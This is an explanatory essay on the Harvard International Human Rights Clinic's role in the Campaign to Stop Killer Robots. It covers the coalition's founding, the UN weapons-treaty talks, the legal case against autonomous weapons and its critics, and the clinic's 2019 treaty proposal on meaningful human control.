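# The Harvard International Human Rights Clinic's role in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

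## The coalition and the clinic's place in it

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons systems. Once activated, these weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets without a further human decision. NGOs formed the coalition in October 2012, launched it in London in April 2013 and later shortened its name to Stop Killer Robots. It first called for states to agree a pre-emptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons", before they came into use. The coalition used this term for systems that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. In this usage, control is meaningful when people understand a weapon well enough, and have enough time and power over it, for its use of force to be their own decision.

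The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School has worked alongside the coalition since it began. In a law school clinic, students do legal work for outside clients and partners, supervised by experienced lawyers. The clinic and Human Rights Watch jointly published *Losing Humanity*, an early and influential report on the weapons, in November 2012, and the clinic drafted the treaty proposal that the coalition adopted in 2019. Human Rights Watch, a research and advocacy organisation based in New York, coordinated the coalition until 2021. Bonnie Docherty, the lawyer who led the clinic's work on the subject, holds posts at both institutions, which is much of the reason it is difficult to say what the clinic did.

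### How the coalition began

Mary Wareham, advocacy director of Human Rights Watch's arms division, told Collective 20 in an interview that autonomous weapons had been on the division's list of concerns for years, but that it lacked the time and resources to take them up. In 2011 the staff decided they had to act. Wareham recalls in *Passing the Baton* that Human Rights Watch invited a dozen activists from a handful of organisations to a discussion in October 2012, and that they agreed to start a campaign, though it had no funds, staff or website.

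The launch announcement, Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), dates that meeting to 19 October 2012, in New York, and counts seven founding NGOs. By the launch, nine organisations sat on the steering committee, which makes the coalition's decisions:

- Human Rights Watch
- the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists, ethicists and lawyers
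- the Nobel Women's Initiative
- the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs
- the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom
- Article 36, from Britain
- Association for Aid and Relief Japan
- Mines Action Canada
- IKV Pax Christi, from the Netherlands, now called PAX

Many of these people already knew each other. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch chaired the civil society coalition against landmines and cluster munitions. Thomas Nash of Article 36 had coordinated the cluster munitions campaign from 2004 to 2011, and Jody Williams of the Nobel Women's Initiative had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines.

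Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts-Amherst, studies why advocacy groups adopt some causes and ignore others. She had followed autonomous weapons since 2007, well before the campaign existed, as one of the cases for a book. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, she writes that members of the robot arms control committee had been raising the issue since 2004, but that other advocacy groups virtually ignored them until a large organisation, Human Rights Watch, published its 2012 report calling for a ban. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined a steering committee.

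The founders met on 19 October, a month before the report came out on 19 November, so its publication cannot have brought them together. Williams had already called for a ban in a journal article in April 2011, and Article 36 had done so in March 2012. But these details mostly support Carpenter's argument, because although both were respected, no coalition followed until Human Rights Watch issued the invitations.

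Her account credits the 2012 report to Human Rights Watch alone. If other NGOs joined the coalition because of the standing of the organisation behind the call, then the clinic's co-authorship helps explain what the coalition argued much more than why so many groups joined it. But Docherty (2014), in *Taking on 'Killer Robots'*, noted that the UN's website credited *Losing Humanity* with bringing the issue to "the international community's attention", which suggests that the text itself had some influence on diplomats.

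### The forum in Geneva

Governments took up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty prohibiting or restricting weapons that states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The treaty has separate protocols for particular weapons, including one from 1995 that banned blinding lasers before they were used. The coalition at first hoped for a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons. Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, counted 123 member states, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, whose membership is the main attraction of working through the CCW. The talks on autonomous weapons opened in May 2014 with 87 states attending and led up to a conference in Geneva in November 2026.

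The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. At the April 2016 meeting, according to Wareham, the chair needed four drafts to reach a recommendation that states "may decide to establish" a formal Group of Governmental Experts. China was dissatisfied but accepted the text. Many delegations had spoken of "meaningful human control", and the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The agreed wording was "appropriate human involvement", which Wareham called awkward. States set up the expert group that December. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2018) later listed 26 states in favour of a ban, while France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any move to negotiate new law, which was enough to block negotiations under the consensus rule.

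NGOs could attend CCW meetings, make statements and hold side briefings. They could not submit working papers, although the CCW's website linked to a coalition briefing note in 2018. Their influence therefore depended on the documents they handed to delegates and the arguments they made in formal statements or over lunch. Legal reports timed for the meetings were well suited to this.

### Member, partner or guest?

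The clinic was not formally a founder of the coalition. It does not appear on the 2013 steering committee, and the launch announcement opened membership to NGOs, community groups and professional associations, none of which quite describes a unit of a law school. In May 2014, Docherty distinguished the clinic from the coalition, describing Human Rights Watch and the clinic as calling for a ban and the coalition as "making the same call".

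Stop Killer Robots' current *Member organisations* page lists the clinic under "Academic Partners", separately from US NGOs and with four other bodies, including a law clinic in Puerto Rico. It counts both NGOs and academic partners when it gives the coalition's size. The page is undated, and neither it nor the founding announcement establishes when the clinic became an academic partner or whether partners can vote. The coalition's *About Us* page names a steering committee of twelve, which includes Human Rights Watch but not the clinic.

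In the early years the clinic took part through Human Rights Watch. Wareham's delegation lists for 2016 and 2018 have no entry for Harvard and place Docherty and her students under Human Rights Watch. These headings don't reliably show affiliation, however. The 2018 list also places Toby Walsh, a professor at the University of New South Wales, under Human Rights Watch, along with Johan Andresen, a guest speaker who chaired the ethics council of Norway's government pension fund. The headings probably show which organization registered each person with the UN.

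The clinic was an academic partner that supplied much of the coalition's legal research. Over the years it contributed to sustained legal analysis that the coalition used, and Docherty presented the coalition's treaty proposals to governments. The label "legal and research arm" describes this output fairly well but is wrong about the structure, because the clinic was a separate institution that did not act on the coalition's instructions and published under its own name and that of Human Rights Watch. Other members also did legal and research work. Wareham described Human Rights Watch's own approach to the issue as a legal one, and Article 36, the robot arms control committee and Amnesty International all produced research for the same meetings.

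### Who did what

Wareham ran the coalition. She led its delegations in Geneva, including one of about 40 people from a dozen member groups in April 2016, and dealt with the officials in charge of the talks. In February 2018, before the April session, she met the chair of the expert group, the president of the CCW's annual meeting and several key governments. She also spoke in the closed consultations of 2016 and asked states to keep clear language on human control.

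Docherty led the legal research. *Bonnie Docherty*, from Human Rights Watch, lists her as senior arms adviser at that organization and, at Harvard, as a lecturer on law and director of the clinic's Armed Conflict and Civilian Protection Initiative. She had done similar work on the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. She later gave legal advice, from her clinic post, to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons during the negotiation of the 2017 nuclear ban treaty. *The Guardian* published an opinion piece by her during the April 2018 meeting.

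The students researched and drafted under her supervision, and some went with her to the UN. She took a group to the first CCW meeting in May 2014, where the clinic and Human Rights Watch released two papers. In April 2016 they brought a 16-page report on meaningful human control, which Wareham placed first among the coalition's contributions to that meeting.

The students also took notes, which is the best-documented part of their work in Geneva. Wareham published an account of each meeting for the coalition and listed her sources at the start. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015) drew on statements that governments had posted online, notes from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and notes by Docherty and her student Jessica Anderson. The student note-takers were Lan Mei and Kristen Zornada in 2016, and Paras Shah and Ann Madding in 2018.

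The students' notes were useful because the questions and asides after a panel, unlike prepared statements that go online, have no text until someone writes them down. The alternative was listening to hours of UN audio. Wareham's summaries include many such remarks. Egypt's delegate asked in 2016 whether there were any circumstances in which killer robots would be okay. Chile's representative told the campaigners to "put us on the list" of states calling for a ban. The coalition used that list as one of its main tools for pressing governments, and keeping it accurate required people in the room who listened to everything. Wareham does not mark which lines came from whose notes, so the students' contribution to any particular passage cannot be identified.

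Article 36, a small British organisation, is named after a provision of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requiring states to review the legality of new weapons. Its specialists, chiefly Richard Moyes, worked on policy concepts, such as what a treaty should regulate and in what terms. For the April 2016 meeting, Human Rights Watch and the clinic instead looked for precedents for human control in existing law, and argued that such control promotes compliance with international humanitarian law (the laws of war) and human rights law. Moyes and Heather Roff, of Arizona State University and the robot arms control committee, wrote about meaningful human control in relation to artificial intelligence, while Article 36 circulated papers on control over individual attacks and on the limits of national weapons reviews. The two lines of work overlapped and supported the same demand.

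### After Human Rights Watch stepped back

The coalition had no full-time staff for more than five years. Its first full-time employee, Isabelle Jones, joined in June 2018, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Our team*. Until then, its members and their friends did the work, so a supply of supervised law students was very useful.

Wareham stepped down as coordinator in March 2021 and returned to New Zealand, though she stayed at Human Rights Watch. According to the annual report that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2022) issued for the preceding year, the coalition's own staff took over leadership under the guidance of Article 36. That report still uses the coalition's longer name, while Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* (2024), which covers April 2021 to March 2022, uses the shorter one. The titles indicate that the name changed after the handover, but not the exact date.

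The coalition's final step was to become legally independent. Mines Action Canada had been managing its money and personnel. In its report on 2025, Stop Killer Robots says it took over these functions as an active Swiss association with its own secretariat. According to Genève internationale's *Stop Killer Robots*, the coalition has been led from Geneva since January 2025, when Nicole van Rooijen, previously of the International Committee of the Red Cross, became executive director. The coalition now has a head of policy, Elizabeth Minor, who came from Article 36 in August 2025, and researchers who monitor automated decision-making. It can now do much of the work it once relied on others to do. The clinic's closest collaborator went from coordinating the coalition to holding one of twelve seats on its committee.

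The campaign's membership kept growing. The latest figure is in Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June.

| Date | Size of the coalition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2013 | 29 organisations | World Politics Review |
| May 2014 | 51 NGOs | Docherty |
| March 2021 | 172 NGOs in 62 countries | Wareham |
| Year to March 2021 | 174 organisations in 66 countries | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
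| 2025 or later | more than 270 NGOs in over 70 countries | Genève internationale |
| June 2026 | more than 300 organisations | Human Rights Watch |

The coalition's recent totals include academic partners, while the early counts seem to cover only NGOs, but the growth is far too large for this difference to matter.

### Whose work is it?

The launch announcement of April 2013 already credits *Losing Humanity* in three ways. The profile of Human Rights Watch describes it as a joint report with the clinic, the list of further reading presents it as a Human Rights Watch report, and the notes on spokespersons call it "Docherty's report". Human Rights Watch (2013) named both institutions in its own release the same day.

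The credit given for later joint reports varied with the partner announcing them. In December 2021 the two partners issued *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*. The release from Human Rights Watch (2021) opens by attributing the report to Human Rights Watch. *Legal Uncertainty, Growing Concerns Show Urgent Need for Regulation* (2021), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, has nearly the same opening sentence but adds the clinic. For the next joint report, in 2022, the clinic put its own name first in *New Report Identifies More Effective Routes to Protecting Civilians, Avoiding Insecurity*. Journalists used whichever partner's version reached them. Among the headlines that Wareham collected in April 2016, *Eurasia Review* had "HRW Argues for Human Control", and six days later *Harvard Law Today* had a "Human Rights Clinic report".

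Docherty's speaking engagements are harder to attribute to one institution than the publications are. In April 2020 she addressed a forum that the German foreign ministry had organised for 63 countries. In its annual report, the coalition identifies her as "of Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law Clinic" and says she presented the treaty elements that the coalition wanted. For a panel at the UN General Assembly six months later, the same report lists her only as "of Human Rights Watch", though nothing suggests that her role had changed.

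Each organisation put its own name first, and Human Rights Watch's was the one that editors knew. The two do not seem to have quarrelled over credit, but the clinic's contribution is harder to measure because the better-known partner tends to get the credit, as it did in Carpenter's account. The students' research and notes can be credited to the clinic, the coordination to Human Rights Watch, and the positions that the steering committee adopted to the coalition, whoever wrote the first draft. Docherty wrote the joint reports while working for both institutions, with students and colleagues at both, so it is fair to credit both for them.

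## The legal case the clinic wrote, and its critics

The clinic and Human Rights Watch argued for a ban in a series of joint reports. The first, the 50-page *Losing Humanity*, contains most of their case. According to Harvard Law School's summary, *IHRC report outlines concerns about killer robots*, the report's central claim was that the weapons would lack the human qualities that check the killing of civilians.

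In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and the clinic classified robotic weapons by how much a person is involved in each attack. A weapon with a "human in the loop" attacks only on a person's command. One with a "human on the loop" attacks on its own, but a supervisor can override it. One with the human "out of the loop" attacks without human input or supervision. They counted every out-of-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous. They also counted any weapon with supervision so limited that it makes no practical difference, because otherwise a state could escape a ban by putting an operator in front of a screen.

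*Losing Humanity*, the 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and the clinic, argued that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the laws of war. No such weapons existed yet, though some experts expected them within 20 to 30 years. The report argued that they would also remove two non-legal restraints, soldiers' compassion and politicians' reluctance to lose troops. Its summary discussed accountability in a single paragraph. The report called on states to ban the weapons' development, production and use through a treaty and national laws, and to review component technologies from the start of development. It also asked roboticists to write a code of conduct.

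Docherty and Matthew Griechen later wrote a chapter for campaigners, "Legal Arguments", that set out the case. The coalition's website also hosted *Reviewing the Record* (2019), in which Human Rights Watch listed the joint reports and briefly summarized each.

### Could a machine obey the laws of war?

Human Rights Watch and the clinic argued that the two most relevant legal rules, distinction and proportionality, both need human judgment. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and to spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. To tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, a soldier reads intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and posture. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm it would probably cause is excessive compared with the military advantage.

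Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, replied in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2013 that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if it has no lawful use. A rifle is not illegal just because someone can shoot a civilian with it. "Not every battlespace contains civilians", he wrote, so an autonomous weapon could be lawful in some places even if it were very bad at telling civilians from combatants. With Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, he added that people would still make the difficult judgments, but earlier, when they programmed and launched the weapon. An operator who sent a weapon that could not distinguish civilians into a crowded area would commit a war crime under existing law.

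The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman went on to argue on policy grounds against a ban. They wanted states to apply the existing laws of war and let shared expectations about proper use develop gradually, in part through informal processes. They pointed out that research on autonomous decision-making was only a couple of decades old, and said it might produce weapons that misidentify fewer targets or need less explosive force. They thought a ban would give up these possible benefits in advance and would probably fail.

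Docherty drafted the reply with three students, Evelyn Kachaje, Joseph Klingler and Yukti Choudhary, according to the International Human Rights Clinic. In *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), Human Rights Watch and the clinic responded to 12 objections in turn.

They answered Schmitt with the example of cluster munitions. Defenders of those weapons used to say that a military could lawfully drop them on an isolated target in the desert, but militaries then used them widely in populated areas. The example is a good reason to distrust narrow exceptions, but in using it they conceded Schmitt's legal point that a weapon with a lawful use is not unlawful in itself. That leaves an argument for making new law, which the coalition wanted anyway, so the concession weakens its case less than one might think.

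They argued, against Anderson and Waxman, that informal norms would come too late, because states rarely give up weapons they have already paid for. They said a ban would be easier to enforce than a set of conditions, since nobody would have to examine each attack for compliance, and would stigmatise the weapons even among states that never joined. They also borrowed the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the threatened harm is serious or irreversible. Their use of the principle is weak in how it weighs the downsides of a ban. They counted the expense of negotiating a treaty and found it small, but Anderson and Waxman were worried about the civilians whom better weapons might have spared. They addressed that concern under a separate objection, where they called such benefits unlikely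 and said that moral concerns should override them.

Their best argument on proportionality is that a commander who activates a weapon hours before it fires must predict who will be nearby. The legal test is whether a reasonable commander would have launched the attack, and the answer depends on who is there when the weapon fires. More capable software does not improve what the commander knows at launch, but a shorter mission over a smaller area makes the prediction more reliable. The argument therefore supports limits on time and place at least as well as it supports a ban.

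In 2014 both sides were speculating about weapons that nobody had built. There is now some evidence, though less than the headlines suggest. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, holds that the autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in complex urban settings. It bases this on the argument made in 2012, that machines lack a genuine understanding of context, and not on a count of mistakes. It also classes the Switchblade and the Shahed-136, two attack drones deployed in Ukraine, as "human in the loop". The weapons it lists as out of the loop are Israel's Harpy, which seeks out air defences, and an American cluster bomb whose submunitions seek the heat of vehicles.

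Two points support Schmitt. Militaries already have weapons that find targets without a person, and these look for equipment, which is far easier to recognise than a civilian. GIGA also accepts that a demilitarised zone, with no civilians in it, may be a fairly simple setting for such a system. Neither point shows how well a weapon would pick out fighters in a town, which is the case that worried the clinic. Human Rights Watch has documented Israel's military use of automated digital tools, but a tool that helps people choose targets differs from a weapon that attacks them without a further decision.

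The older reports are weakest where they say that machines "must be programmed in advance" and that no programmer can foresee every situation, because a system that learns from examples does not need a rule for each one. GIGA raises a newer difficulty. Some systems go on learning after deployment, so a legal review beforehand cannot establish how they will behave later, though this doesn't apply to systems whose training stops before they are fielded. GIGA also acknowledges that AI cannot yet fully match a trained soldier's judgment, "but this may soon change". It is plausible that today's weapons could not reliably obey the law in a crowded town, but the claim that no machine ever could is much harder to defend now than it was in 2012.

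### Who would answer for an unlawful killing

Suppose an army sends a fully autonomous weapon to attack fighters near a village. The weapon's makers designed it to comply with the law, and it did well in testing. It kills a farmer carrying a spade, although any reasonable soldier would have seen that he was not a fighter.

*Mind the Gap*, a 38-page report that Human Rights Watch and the clinic published in April 2015, considers everyone a court might hold responsible for a death like this. It first rules out the weapon itself, because a crime requires a guilty mind as well as an act, international courts try only human beings, and punishment means nothing to a machine.

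The operator who launched it would be directly responsible only if he or she meant to commit a crime, which nobody here did. The commander might seem a better candidate, because international law punishes commanders who fail to prevent or punish the crimes of their subordinates. For the farmer's death, a prosecutor would run into trouble on each element of that doctrine:

- A subordinate must have committed a crime, and a machine without intent has not.
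- The commander must have known of the danger, or have had information alarming enough to call for an inquiry. A first killing may come without any.
- The commander must have been able to prevent the act or punish it. No one can punish the weapon, and it may fire too fast for anyone to stop it.
- The commander must have had effective control, which a lost radio link or a malfunction can take away.

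A programmer, too, is criminally liable only if they intended the harm. Several people may have written the software, and each can blame the others or the operator.

The remaining option is a civil suit by the farmer's family. Human Rights Watch and the clinic examined it under American law, reasoning that if claimants could not win in a country so friendly to lawsuits, they would probably not win elsewhere. The US government is immune from suits over its policy choices, its combat activities and events abroad. The manufacturer shares the immunity for combat activities, and is also immune from suits over a weapon's design if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a known danger.

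Even without immunity, the family would struggle to prove a defect. A court can infer that a car's brakes were defective when they fail, but a civilian's death does not by itself show that a weapon failed, because the laws of war allow some incidental deaths. The family could instead argue that the weapon's design made it less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, but American courts have found even cruise control too complicated for that test.

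The gap is less specific to autonomous weapons than the report's title suggests. One of the report's examples of immunity is Iran Air flight 655, a civilian airliner shot down by the American warship *Vincennes*, which had a human crew. The families could sue neither the government nor the maker of the air-defence system. The civil half of the gap therefore already exists, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not close it.

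The criminal half of the argument is more distinctive, though it too has limits. Human Rights Watch and the clinic agreed with Schmitt and Thurnher that a commander is responsible for knowingly using a weapon in an unsuitable place, which leaves only the killings that nobody foresaw. Human soldiers also make honest mistakes that are not crimes, so autonomous weapons create a new gap in criminal responsibility only where a human shooter would have been guilty. After the first such killing the commander has had a warning, but it is unclear whether one machine's error counts as a warning about every machine of the same model, a question a treaty could settle.

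Human Rights Watch and the clinic conceded that a court could assign responsibility to the state "relatively easily". They considered this insufficient, and rejected no-fault compensation too, because they believed that only punishing a person deters others and gives victims justice. Anderson and Waxman had answered such arguments by saying that it would be wrong to give up a real reduction in civilian deaths for the principle that someone must always be to blame. In *Making the Case* (2016), Human Rights Watch and the clinic replied that accountability is a legal duty that prevents future crimes, and not just a principle.

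The accountability gap is real, but the clinic went too far in calling the obstacles "insurmountable". In 2014 it had itself suggested that a ban treaty could make violators responsible for whatever the weapon did. Negotiators could write a similar clause into a treaty that permitted some of these weapons, and make reckless deployment a crime. Better technology alone would not close the gap. It would reduce the number of unlawful killings, but those that still happened would be harder to foresee, which would make it harder to hold anyone responsible.

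### The Martens Clause

Under the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war, people in situations that no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed the clause at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. The Geneva Conventions and several disarmament treaties repeat it.

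In *Heed the Call* (2018), Human Rights Watch and the clinic argued that fully autonomous weapons fail both standards in the Martens Clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. They acknowledged that experts disagree about whether the clause restates customary law, creates an independent rule, or only guides the interpretation of other rules. Schmitt and Thurnher argued that the clause only fills gaps in the law, that such gaps are rare, and that general rules such as distinction already cover these weapons. Human Rights Watch and the clinic replied that those rules cover the weapons only in a general way.

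The best precedent for using the Martens Clause against a weapon is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Experts at Red Cross preparatory meetings found deliberate blinding repugnant, and states banned the lasers without agreeing that existing law already prohibited them. The clause helped bring about that treaty but did not outlaw the lasers by itself. It is more convincing as a reason to negotiate a ban than as proof that a weapon is already illegal.

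The evidence of public conscience is mixed. Carpenter's 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans found that 68 percent of those with a view opposed the weapons. Opposition was 73 percent among serving military personnel, though a sample of 1,000 cannot have included many of them. As evidence of governments' views, *Heed the Call* relies on the April 2018 meeting, where almost every state that spoke stressed human control. It treats this as effectively the same as wanting a ban, which is plainly wrong, because five military powers, including the United States and Russia, were refusing that year to negotiate any new law.

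### Police use and human dignity

The laws of war apply only in war, but a government that bought such weapons for its army could also give them to its police. In *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), Human Rights Watch and the clinic therefore turned to human rights law, which is stricter. It allows a police officer to kill only when necessary to protect life, after other means have failed, and with no more force than the threat requires, whereas the laws of war allow a soldier to shoot an enemy fighter who threatens nobody at that moment.

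The second of these conditions would be hard for a machine to meet. Officers often talk people down by appealing to their reason or feelings, and someone facing a robot may panic and look more dangerous than they are. The two organisations also feared that a ruler could turn such weapons on protesters without worrying that the security forces would refuse to shoot. Their evidence for soldiers' reluctance to kill came largely from studies of firing at enemy troops, and they assumed the reluctance was stronger towards civilians.

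The 2014 report covered the rights to life and to a remedy, and human dignity. Its 61-page successor, *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and the clinic, added peaceful assembly, privacy and non-discrimination. Docherty was its lead author, according to the International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). A weapon might misjudge which protesters are violent, or carry over its developers' biases. Most of these arguments are predictions about performance, which engineers could in principle prove wrong. The privacy argument is about how developers would build the systems, since training them would probably require mass surveillance.

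The dignity argument is that being killed by a machine is a wrong in itself, because a machine cannot grasp what a human life is worth and reduces its target to data points. Docherty's report says, in a passage quoted by the American news site Common Dreams, that this concern would remain even if the weapons made no errors.

Suppose that soldiers fighting through a town would wrongly kill ten civilians, and a machine would wrongly kill four. The argument from distinction would then favour the machine. The accountability argument would still apply to the four deaths, and public opinion might shift in either direction once people saw the record. The case for a ban, which would mean six more deaths, would rest mostly on dignity. Human Rights Watch and the clinic accepted something close to this in 2014, when they wrote that the moral objection "should trump any arguable benefits". Docherty answered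 in 2025 that people often violate human rights but are able to uphold them, while machines can do neither knowingly. That explains how machines differ from human killers, but not why ten deaths would be better than four.

An ordinary artillery shell understands nothing about human life either, and the gunner may never see the people it hits. The natural reply is that a person chose that target at that moment and could have held back. If so, the wrong is the missing human decision more than anything about the machine, and how serious it is depends on how much the person who activated the weapon knew about whom it would strike. The objection also gives no reason to ban weapons that don't attack people, such as missiles that target radars.

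## Meaningful human control and the 2019 treaty proposal

If being killed by a machine is wrong because no human made the decision, a treaty has to specify how much human decision-making is enough. Article 36 took up this question in April 2013, the month the coalition launched. A British defence minister had just told parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet his ministry's doctrine described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as a small technical step, and entirely legal if the system properly applied the laws of war. A person would still have launched that aircraft and set its mission, so the minister's promise ruled out very little.

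Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) proposed a stricter standard, "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The people planning an attack would need adequate information about the area, the target and the weapon's effects. An operator would have to start the attack by a deliberate act, and those involved would have to answer for the outcome. Without the words "individual attacks", the standard could allow a weapon to go from one attack to the next based on a single decision made hours earlier.

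That November the group applied the idea to an existing weapon in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for CCW delegates. The weapon, a sensor-fused artillery shell, searches an area that a commander has chosen and strikes the first object whose heat resembles that of a combat vehicle's engine. A tractor or a school bus might match too. The commander's control therefore depends on how the designers defined a match, how large the area is and how long the search lasts.

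The clinic took up the concept in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a Human Rights Watch paper it brought to Geneva that April. The two organisations cited the NGO Article 36 on what control covers and added legal precedents. The oldest was a 1907 Hague convention that required unanchored sea mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. The organisations also argued that if the law required control, a court could convict a commander merely for using a weapon without it, which would close much of the accountability gap.

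The clinic and Human Rights Watch still asked states only for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They defined these as weapons that operate without meaningful human control, so banning them and requiring such control seemed to be the same demand.

### How the clinic drafted the proposal

The clinic worked on the coalition's treaty proposal for about a year. By its own account (International Human Rights Clinic, 2020), the team reviewed governments' positions, legal precedents and technical publications. It consulted lawyers, ethicists, technology experts and campaigners at UN conferences and the coalition's global meeting in Argentina in February 2020. Six students did research, analysis and writing: Alev Erhan, Ayako Fujihara, Matthew Griechen, Richard Millett, Daniel Moubayed and Shaiba Rather.

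The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots distributed its main paper, *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, in November 2019. A question-and-answer companion followed in February 2020. The main paper had been out for three months by the time of the Argentina meeting, and the team arrived with its publications in four languages, so the meeting probably did more to explain the proposal than to change it.

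The coalition issued both papers under its own name but, unusually, noted that Docherty, of Human Rights Watch and the clinic, had prepared them with the support of her students.

Two of the main ideas came from Article 36's *Target profiles*, a paper Richard Moyes published in August 2019, and Docherty credits it in her footnotes. Moyes sorted weapons by what a person specifies in advance. The user of a gun or an ordinary bomb decides where and when force will land, while the user of a landmine, a missile-defence system or a sensor-fused shell decides what kind of thing to hit, and the weapon applies force wherever its sensors find a match. Moyes used "target profile" for the pattern that counts as a match. A common anti-personnel mine has a very crude profile, any weight over about 10 kilograms, so an animal can set it off as well as a soldier.

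Docherty used this division to set the treaty's scope. The treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor inputs, no matter how sophisticated it is.

She also took from Moyes the idea of banning systems that target people, even when humans control them. He shared the dignity objection to such systems, and thought that keeping civilians out of the area would neither answer that objection nor help soldiers trying to surrender.

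*A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* (Moyes 2019), published on 25 November, set out nearly the same plan as the coalition's: a broad category, some prohibitions within it, and positive obligations for everything else. The two papers came out in the same month, but Moyes had already recommended that combination in a paper that August. The clinic's additions seem to be the division of control into three components and the extension to police use, since Moyes had written his rules for armed conflict.

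### What the treaty would require

The first of the proposal's three core obligations is a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. Docherty tied this duty to conduct rather than to a type of machine so that it would cover unforeseen technology and apply to policing as well as war.

The prohibitions would bar states from developing, producing or using weapons that are unacceptable by design. These include systems whose design rules out meaningful human control, for example because they are too complex for their users to understand. The November paper adds that the treaty "could" also prohibit systems that select people as targets, and the February companion makes that ban a definite part of the proposal.

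The positive obligations cover all the remaining weapons within the treaty's scope. States would have to ensure that soldiers and police used them only with meaningful human control. A treaty might, for instance, require operators to understand a system before activating it, set minimum standards of reliability, or limit where and how long the system may operate. It would also include the usual provisions for reporting, verification and regular meetings.

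The content of these duties depends on what control consists of. Docherty divided it into three groups of components:

- **Decision-making:** the operator understands the surroundings and how the system works, including what it might identify as a target, and has enough time to deliberate.
- **Technological:** the system is predictable and reliable, passes relevant information to the operator, and allows a person to intervene after activation.
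- **Operational:** there are limits on the area, the duration, the types of target, and the time between a person's legal assessment and the use of force.

Much of this resembles a list that Article 36 (2016) had given to CCW delegates, although Docherty credited international discussions and "numerous publications" in general. Article 36 had counted accountability as an element of control, whereas in the 2019 paper it is a reason for wanting control.

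No component is enough by itself, and the paper leaves negotiators to decide which should become legal requirements. That is reasonable for an opening proposal, but it means nobody can tell from the text alone whether a particular weapon would comply.

### Trying it on actual and imagined weapons

In the companion to *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Docherty discussed two missile defences, Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun. Both fall within the proposed treaty's scope because they use sensors to detect incoming rockets or missiles and quickly shoot them down. She thought the final treaty would be unlikely to restrict them. They operate within tight parameters in fairly controlled surroundings, they fire at munitions and not people, and a person can override them. An operator has very little time to deliberate over each shot, so most of the human control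 must come from the narrow choice of target and setting. Strong operational limits can apparently make up for a weak decision-making component, though the proposal doesn't specify how far.

Weapons that use machine learning are harder to classify. Suppose a drone recognises military lorries with a neural network that did well in tests, but nobody can tell which features of a lorry it responds to. Docherty gave systems that "apply force based on machine learning" as an example of weapons too complex to understand. Taken literally, this would mean banning most modern image recognition in weapons, but it could also be read more narrowly, as banning only systems whose complexity makes their effects unpredictable.

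Moyes had been more precise. He accepted that a commander need not know the sensor values that trigger an attack, as long as testing had shown what would trigger one, including unintended targets. But he warned that a learned system can mistake an object for a target even when it looks nothing like one to a person, which makes it hard to know what to test. An error rate measured in trials applies only under similar conditions, and an enemy has good reason to change them. The narrower reading is more defensible, and under it the drone's legality would depend on evidence about its performance that the proposal does not specify.

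An invented case illustrates how the obligations fit together. An army launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack. For 20 minutes, it searches a square three kilometres on each side for the heat of armoured vehicles' engines. The operator has just seen current pictures of the area with no civilian traffic, knows that a bus could match the profile, and can call the drone off. A vehicle's crew may die, but the ban on targeting people does not apply because the profile represents the vehicle, not the people in it. The attack would probably be lawful under the proposal.

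If the same drone searches a square 40 kilometres on each side for eight hours, it has almost 180 times the area and 24 times as long, and the operator can no longer say who will drive through. The drone itself is still legal, but this use of it probably is not. If the army instead programs the drone to look for human body heat, the companion paper would ban it even with the 20-minute limit. The proposal contains no numbers, so it cannot settle whether a two-hour search over ten kilometres would be legal.

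### Objections to the standard

Some critics say that "meaningful" is too vague for a treaty. Docherty replied that the law often relies on such standards. Command responsibility, for instance, depends on "effective command and control", and courts, commentators and governments have made such terms more precise over time. Article 36 had argued in 2016 that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until states agreed on what the control consisted of.

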